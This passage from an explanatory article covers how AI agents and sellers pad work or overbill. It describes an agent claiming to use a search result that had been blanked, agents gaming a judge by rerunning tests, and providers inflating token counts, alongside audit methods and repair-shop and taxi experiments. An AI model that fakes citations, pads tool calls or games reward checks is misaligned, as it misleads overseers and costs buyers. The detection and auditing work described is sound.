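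*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and limits the term to tools that retrieve information, because these are the easiest to ignore. When an agent runs a calculation, the output usually goes straight into the answer, and an error is easy to see. A web page affects the answer only through the agent's reasoning, so a search the agent ignored can look just like one it used.

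Ma and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the contents of a search result with the single word "content". The agent, DeepResearcher, which was trained to give correct answers in the correct format, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The researchers say they saw this consistently, but print only one example and give no count.

Their remedy numbers every piece of evidence that a tool returns. Before the agent reasons any further, it has to state whether the last result was helpful and, if so, cite the numbers of the passages it will use. The reward then averages three parts:

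1. Citation: each step earns 1 point if the citations exist and match the statement, and −1 otherwise. The program takes the average over all steps.
2. Sensitivity: the program picks one step and changes the evidence. If the agent had called it helpful, the program swaps the cited passages for text on another topic and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6 points, and no change earns nothing. If the agent had called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-sounding passage and rewards a rise.
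3. Answer: early in training, this part depends mainly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, according to a judge model. As the agent's answers improve, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity test is the most valuable of the three because an agent can learn to cite passages as easily as it learns to call tools. The test changes the evidence to check whether the agent's own assessment depends on what the passages contain. It doesn't quite test whether the answer depends on them, because the program measures only the word "helpful" and doesn't let the agent finish the task with the altered evidence.

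Ma and colleagues compared their agent with a version of DeepResearcher that had the same tools. A judge model marked 67.2% of their agent's answers correct on HotpotQA, against 61.7% of DeepResearcher's, and 78.0% against 67.4% on a similar test, 2Wiki. The two agents also used their tools differently. DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it found. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score on biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered their agent's only from 45.6 to 43.9.

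These are good signs that the agent used its searches better, but they don't show that it made fewer. Ma and colleagues report how calls were divided among the tools, but not how many the agent made per question. Their reward also gives the agent little reason to search less, because a useless search that it honestly labels unhelpful still earns the full citation point, so adding more of them doesn't lower the average.

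An agent that answers without searching gets no credit for citation or evidence, so even a correct answer scores at most a third of a point. The reward therefore effectively encourages a first search whether or not the question needs one. That is reasonable when a buyer wants every claim sourced. For questions the agent can answer from memory, the developer would have to drop the requirement for citations and evidence, and for long tasks, add a small penalty for searches that find nothing useful.

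### Read the trajectories

Someone who commissions work from an agent often has no control over its training, but can usually get a record of its steps. The number of calls in that record means little by itself. These steps give it something to be compared with:

1. Collect tasks that resemble real requests. OpenAI does this before releasing a model by taking recent conversations, removing the older model's reply and having the new model write its own. The retailer could reuse its last twenty research requests.
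2. Run each task several times with tools and several times without them. The difference in success rates shows what the tools contribute.
3. Among the successful runs of each task, compare the typical number of calls with the smallest. If one run succeeded with eight calls and the others took about thirty, the extra calls need an explanation.
4. Have a program count exact repeats, runs that ended without an answer and the share of calls that went to each tool.
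5. In a sample of runs, trace each result forward. Record whether the agent cited it, used it to choose its next step or never referred to it again.
6. In a few runs, replace a result that the agent relied on with text about something else, and let the agent finish. If it still reports the original figure and cites the replaced source, the citation is decorative.

A developer should repeat these measurements during training. If calls per task keep rising while the success rate stays flat, some part of the reward probably favors extra calls, perhaps a judge that gives higher scores for visible diligence.

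*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward that includes a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the fix. An agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. To prevent this, automatic checks detect consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. Each step scores −1 if it fails a check and 0 if it passes, so an agent can't earn points from the checks.

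Most of these patterns have an innocent version, so the owner has to look at what happened before and after the call.

| Pattern | Points to padding when | Warranted when |
|---|---|---|
| The same call again | Nothing has changed since the last one | The first call failed and the agent corrected it, or the agent edited the program it is testing |
| Many searches on one point | The queries are rewordings and return the same pages | Sources disagree, or the recommendation depends on the figure |
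| Results that the report never uses | The agent carries on as if it had not seen them | The search ruled something out and changed the next step |
| Tools on a question the agent can answer without them | The answer and its reliability stay the same | The facts may have changed, or the buyer needs a source |
| Nearly all calls to one tool | The agent lists pages but never opens them | The task needs only that tool |
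| No answer at the end | The agent kept calling until it reached the limit | The agent reports what is missing and why it could not find it |

The exception for corrected calls matters in practice. Dariani and colleagues observed their chemistry agent read an error message, fix the argument, and call the tool again. A program that counted only tool names would have recorded the second call as a repeat, but without that call, every later step that used the result would have failed.

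Sensible searches that find nothing are the hardest tool calls to judge. Suppose the bicycle agent checks whether Portugal plans to change its import duties, finds no such plan and leaves the subject out of the report. If the owner traced results forward, the search would count as unused. But if one such search in ten turns up a change that would reverse the recommendation, the retailer should want the agent to make all ten. The owner therefore has to judge this kind of search by how often it changes the advice over many reports.

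## Check the hours and tokens that are billed

Reading an agent's trajectory reveals padding only if the reader knows enough about the task to recognize unnecessary steps. Buyers often don't, which may be why they hired someone. Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the customer how much of it the customer needs. Common examples are medical care, car repairs and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. A market report from a consultant or an AI agent is also a credence good.

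*The effect of priming on fraud* separates two ways of exploiting such a customer. Overtreatment, or padding, means doing more work than the customer needs, as when a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only a tune-up. Overcharging means billing for work that the seller did not do. The consultant on the electric-bicycle report would be padding by repeating ten interviews, and overcharging by billing for ten interviews that never took place. The retailer can detect overcharging just by finding out what the consultant did, but detecting padding requires knowing what the report needed.

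### Computer repairs with and without insurance

*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) tested whether computer repair shops charge more when someone else is paying. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), secret shoppers took computers with the same deliberate defect, a bad memory module, to 61 Austrian shops. They followed identical scripts, except that half said they had insurance for the repair.

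The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, or at least €126. Every computer had the same fault, so harder repairs cannot explain the difference. A padding test similarly holds the useful content fixed. Kerschbamer and colleagues attribute the higher bills mainly to unneeded parts and overcharged working time.

The counts for parts and repairs are small. According to TechSpot's *You're likely to get charged more*, five shops charged for unneeded repairs, and all five believed that the customer had insurance. If insurance made no difference, all five would be in the insured group only about 3% of the time. Four other shops, two in each group, billed for parts they had not installed. The analysis left out three shops that said the computer was beyond repair or not worth repairing.

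Working time is harder to classify than parts. An unneeded part is still in the computer after the repair, so an expert can find it. An extra hour on the bill leaves no trace in the computer, so an expert can't tell whether the technician worked slowly or didn't work that hour at all.

Kerschbamer and colleagues also asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more. Most chose the explanation that these customers care less about keeping the cost down because a third party pays. That fits the experiment, but it is the shops' opinion about their trade, not an admission of what they did. The experiment is good evidence that sellers take advantage of customers who seem unlikely to object. It does not show how much a fixed price would have saved, because it changed who would pay the bill, not how the shop calculated it.

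### Taxi rides in Athens

Two experiments with taxis in Athens distinguish padding from false billing more clearly, because a satellite tracker can record exactly how far the driver went. In the first, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and three colleagues varied what passengers appeared to know. Drivers padded the trip with significantly longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the best route. False billing was about 15 percentage points more likely when passengers seemed not to know the local tariff. The passenger's apparent wealth made no difference.

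In the second experiment, all the passengers said that they were not from Athens, and half added that their employer would reimburse the fare. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013), an early version of the paper covering 256 rides, describes the procedure. Four assistants, two women and two men, took separate taxis along the same route a minute or two apart, so they met the same traffic and weather. Two of the four mentioned the employer. All four asked for a receipt, so that request cannot explain the results. The researchers compared each ride with the shortest of the four to detect detours, then calculated the correct fare for the distance driven to detect overcharging.

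*Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (LSE Business Review, 2017) summarizes the published study of 400 taxi rides. Drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of those who did not. Mentioning the employer raised the average fare by 6.7% but did not lead to longer detours. A University of Cologne press release, *Taxi rides on business trips are more expensive than on private trips* (2017), breaks down the 112 overcharged rides. In almost 77% of them, the driver added an invented surcharge, such as one for a trip to the airport. In 14 rides, the driver manipulated the meter or charged the night rate during the day.

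Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that drivers preferred false charges because a detour uses fuel and time. In an early version of their paper, drivers who overcharged reimbursed passengers did so by an average of €3.53. At the daytime rate of €0.68 per kilometer, a driver would have had to drive another 5.2 kilometers to add that much to the meter. The passenger might also have objected to the delay, even with an employer paying the fare.

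Billing for work that was never done earns the same reward, b, as padding, but its cost, k, is almost zero apart from the risk of getting caught. An employer who checked only whether the driver took a sensible route would have missed the extra cost of these rides.

Drivers may also feel more comfortable cheating a company than a person. Balafoutas and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that it would not explain why the charges rose but the distance did not. The employer's bill is the same under either explanation.

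These results come from small transactions with strangers, and a consultant who hopes for repeat business has more to lose by padding. GAO's 2022 audit of hourly contracts did not measure padding. To measure it, an auditor would need something like the repair experiment, with several contractors doing a job whose requirements the auditor already knew.

A buyer can still check for the two abuses separately. To test whether the interviews took place, the retailer could call three of the people the consultant claims to have interviewed. It could then read the notes from a few interviews in order and mark where they stopped adding anything, because the later interviews may have been unnecessary even if they took place.

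### Paying for AI by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a fixed price per token, so they earn more when an answer contains more tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another and cannot see everything the other does. The user delegates to the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider knows which tokens the model generated, but the user sees only the text and the number of tokens billed.

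That number is open to manipulation because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Leaving aside any cost of preparing the false report,

**provider's profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated**

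Extra reported tokens raise the first term and leave the second unchanged. The user gets the same text, so nothing in the answer looks wrong.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then ask which prices would remove the incentive to misreport. They consider prices that add up, so that the charge for an answer is the sum of the charges for its tokens. The argument has three steps:

1. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split could gain by reporting the dearer one. Every split of the same text must therefore cost the same.
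2. One possible split breaks the text into single characters. The price of any longer token must therefore equal the total price of its characters.
3. If every character has the same price, the only remaining possibility is to charge for the number of characters.

A provider can convert a price per token to a price per character by dividing it by the average number of characters per token. At $15 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, the price is $3.75 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it costs $0.00003 however the provider splits it. Under the per-token price, it costs $0.00003 as two tokens and $0.00006 as four.

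Paying per character still gives providers an incentive to produce more text, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a provider charges these prices, spends $9 to generate each million tokens, and has a batch of answers that takes a million tokens without padding. The table shows its profit if it reports the batch truthfully, overstates the count by 10%, or makes the answers 10% longer. The last row adds a fixed price for comparison.

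| How the user pays | Truthful report | Count overstated by 10% | Text 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 per million tokens | $6.00 | $7.50 | $6.60 |
| $3.75 per million characters | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.60 |
| $15 for the whole batch | $6.00 | $6.00 | $5.10 |

As with the taxis, false billing earns more than padding because the provider doesn't have to do the work. A price per character removes the $1.50 gain from overstating the count but leaves the $0.60 gain from padding. Only the fixed price makes padding unprofitable, though it encourages skimping.

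Charging per character also shifts some risk to the provider. The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so it earns less on text with few characters per token, which is common in languages other than English. At two characters per token, a million tokens would bring in $7.50 and cost $9. When Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the conversion on answers from a small Llama model, a provider with an average margin of 40% still made a profit on 93.3% of them. Charging per character would also reward providers for fitting more text into each token, which saves computing.

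The buyer can count the characters in an answer, but not in reasoning that the provider hides. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can miss inflated counts when its evidence comes from the provider's own records.

### An incentive is not evidence of cheating

The argument about token counts shows that a dishonest provider could profit, but not that any provider has done so. A large provider might decide that a few percent of extra revenue isn't worth the damage to its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have broken contracts and falsified data when the incentive was strong, and that many smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose. Those are reasons to check a bill, but they give little evidence of how often bills are wrong.

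Competition does not necessarily prevent overbilling. Suppose an honest provider charges $15 per million tokens, and a dishonest rival advertises the same model for $12 but overstates its token counts by 25%. The rival earns the same $15 for the same text while appearing 20% cheaper, so it may attract the honest provider's customers.

Early evidence about actual services concerns a different practice, in which a provider secretly makes a model write more and then counts the tokens correctly. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 third-party services that sell access to models from OpenAI's GPT family and others advertised under OpenAI-style names. They found signs consistent with the practice in 7 of them. Chen and colleagues say that this does not prove deliberate manipulation, because they could not see how the services were set up.

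False alarms alone would rarely produce seven flags. In laboratory tests on four open models, the audit flagged honest setups less than 2% of the time on average, and 7.3% of the time in the worst case. But those rates may not apply to other models. The audit flagged none of the four services advertising GPT-4o-mini but seven of the eleven advertising other models, so some trait of those models might trigger it. Services advertising the same model also got different results. For example, the audit flagged one of the two offering GPT-5.6 Luna. The two services could really differ, or the result could be due to chance, since each service answered only 20 questions. Running the audit on the developer's own service would help distinguish these explanations.

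Chen and colleagues also define the practice broadly, including any undisclosed change that lengthens billable answers, even one intended to improve them. For example, a provider that quietly tells the model to be thorough would count. They cite earlier audits of gateways (services that pass requests on to other companies' models) that found bills off by as much as 62.8%. Because that figure is a maximum, it doesn't show how common large discrepancies are.

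A long answer has at least three possible causes: the model may have learned to pad, the provider may have added an instruction that lengthens answers, or the task may need the length. A high token count for a normal amount of text instead suggests a problem with the bill. These causes need different remedies, and accusing the provider of fraud is appropriate for only some of them.

### When the buyer's own staff run up the bill

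The buyer can create an incentive to use more tokens without the seller's help. In 2026, staff at Meta and Amazon ran up their AI use, which was ranked on leaderboards. This practice is known as tokenmaxxing. The ranking gives employees a reason to use more tokens whether or not the extra tokens improve the work, and the employer pays for them. In the formula for padding, b comes from the ranking, and the employee's own k is close to zero.

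A leaderboard might still encourage people to try a tool they would otherwise ignore. Counting the people who have used the tool for a real task would measure adoption better, because nobody can raise that count by running the same request a thousand times. Once most staff have tried the tool, the employer could track finished work and its cost instead. If a team triples its token use but closes the same number of customer complaints, the leaderboard shows only that the team spent more.

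### Checks that a buyer can make

The **cost per accepted result** is everything the buyer paid, including for rejected work, divided by the number of results it accepted. Suppose the retailer sends the same 20 research requests to two AI providers, and an analyst spends $30 worth of time reviewing each report.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $15 |
| Tokens per report | 600,000 | 300,000 |
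| Bill for 20 reports | $120 | $90 |
| Reports accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Bill per accepted report | $10 | $6 |
| Cost per accepted report, with reviewing | $60 | $46 |

Provider A has the lower price per token but costs more by either measure. Most of the difference in the last row comes from reviewing reports the retailer rejects, so a provider that used fewer tokens but failed more often could easily be a bad bargain. The measure also works for a consultant's hours. It depends on a consistent standard for accepting work, which the retailer should write down before the reports arrive. The analyst should not see the provider's name or the token count.

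The buyer reads a random sample of trajectories, the records of the runs behind accepted and rejected work. If one trajectory in ten contains obvious padding, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that does. The buyer should also read the most expensive runs, but leave them out of the estimate of how common padding is because they are atypical. For each sampled run, the buyer checks whether the important steps took place and whether the task needed them.

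Answering the first question takes evidence from outside the seller's records, where possible. If the agent searches through the retailer's own account with a search company, that account's log gives an independent count of the searches. If the provider runs the searches itself, the trajectory can reveal needless steps but cannot prove that every billed step happened. Answering the second question takes someone who knows the subject, or a comparison with a cheaper run that produced an equally good report.

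A spending cap protects the buyer even if the buyer cannot tell padding from useful work. The buyer can set the cap from its own records of accepted results. If Provider B's accepted reports take between 250,000 and 350,000 tokens, a cap of 500,000 per report leaves room for a difficult request and limits the loss on any one report to $7.50. With only a monthly cap, one runaway task could use up the budget for all the others.

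Chen and colleagues point out that a cap, like a ceiling price, limits the charge but does not show whether anyone inflated it. So the buyer still has to watch the usual cost of a report, and should read a few of the runs that reach the cap before raising it.

**A repeat run by another provider.** The buyer sends a sample of tasks to a second provider and compares the results. If both providers offer the same model, as is often the case when its parameters are public, the comparison can help separate the provider's contribution from the model's. The buyer should use the same settings with both providers and run each task several times, because the length of a model's answers varies by chance.

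The comparison should include characters as well as tokens. Suppose both providers' answers average 8,000 characters, but one provider bills an average of 2,000 tokens per answer and the other bills 2,600. Since the answers are equally long, the buyer should ask how the second provider counts tokens and whether the bill includes hidden reasoning. If the second provider's answers instead average 12,000 characters and 3,000 tokens, both providers bill one token per four characters, and the extra cost comes from longer text. An added instruction, a different reasoning setting or another version of the model could explain the extra length.

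A buyer can check whether a provider is good value by comparing it with a second provider that uses a different model. If the second provider's reports are cheaper and pass the same acceptance test as often, the buyer can switch without first finding out why the original ones cost more. The comparison cannot show whether the first provider billed honestly, because different models split text into tokens differently and write at different lengths.
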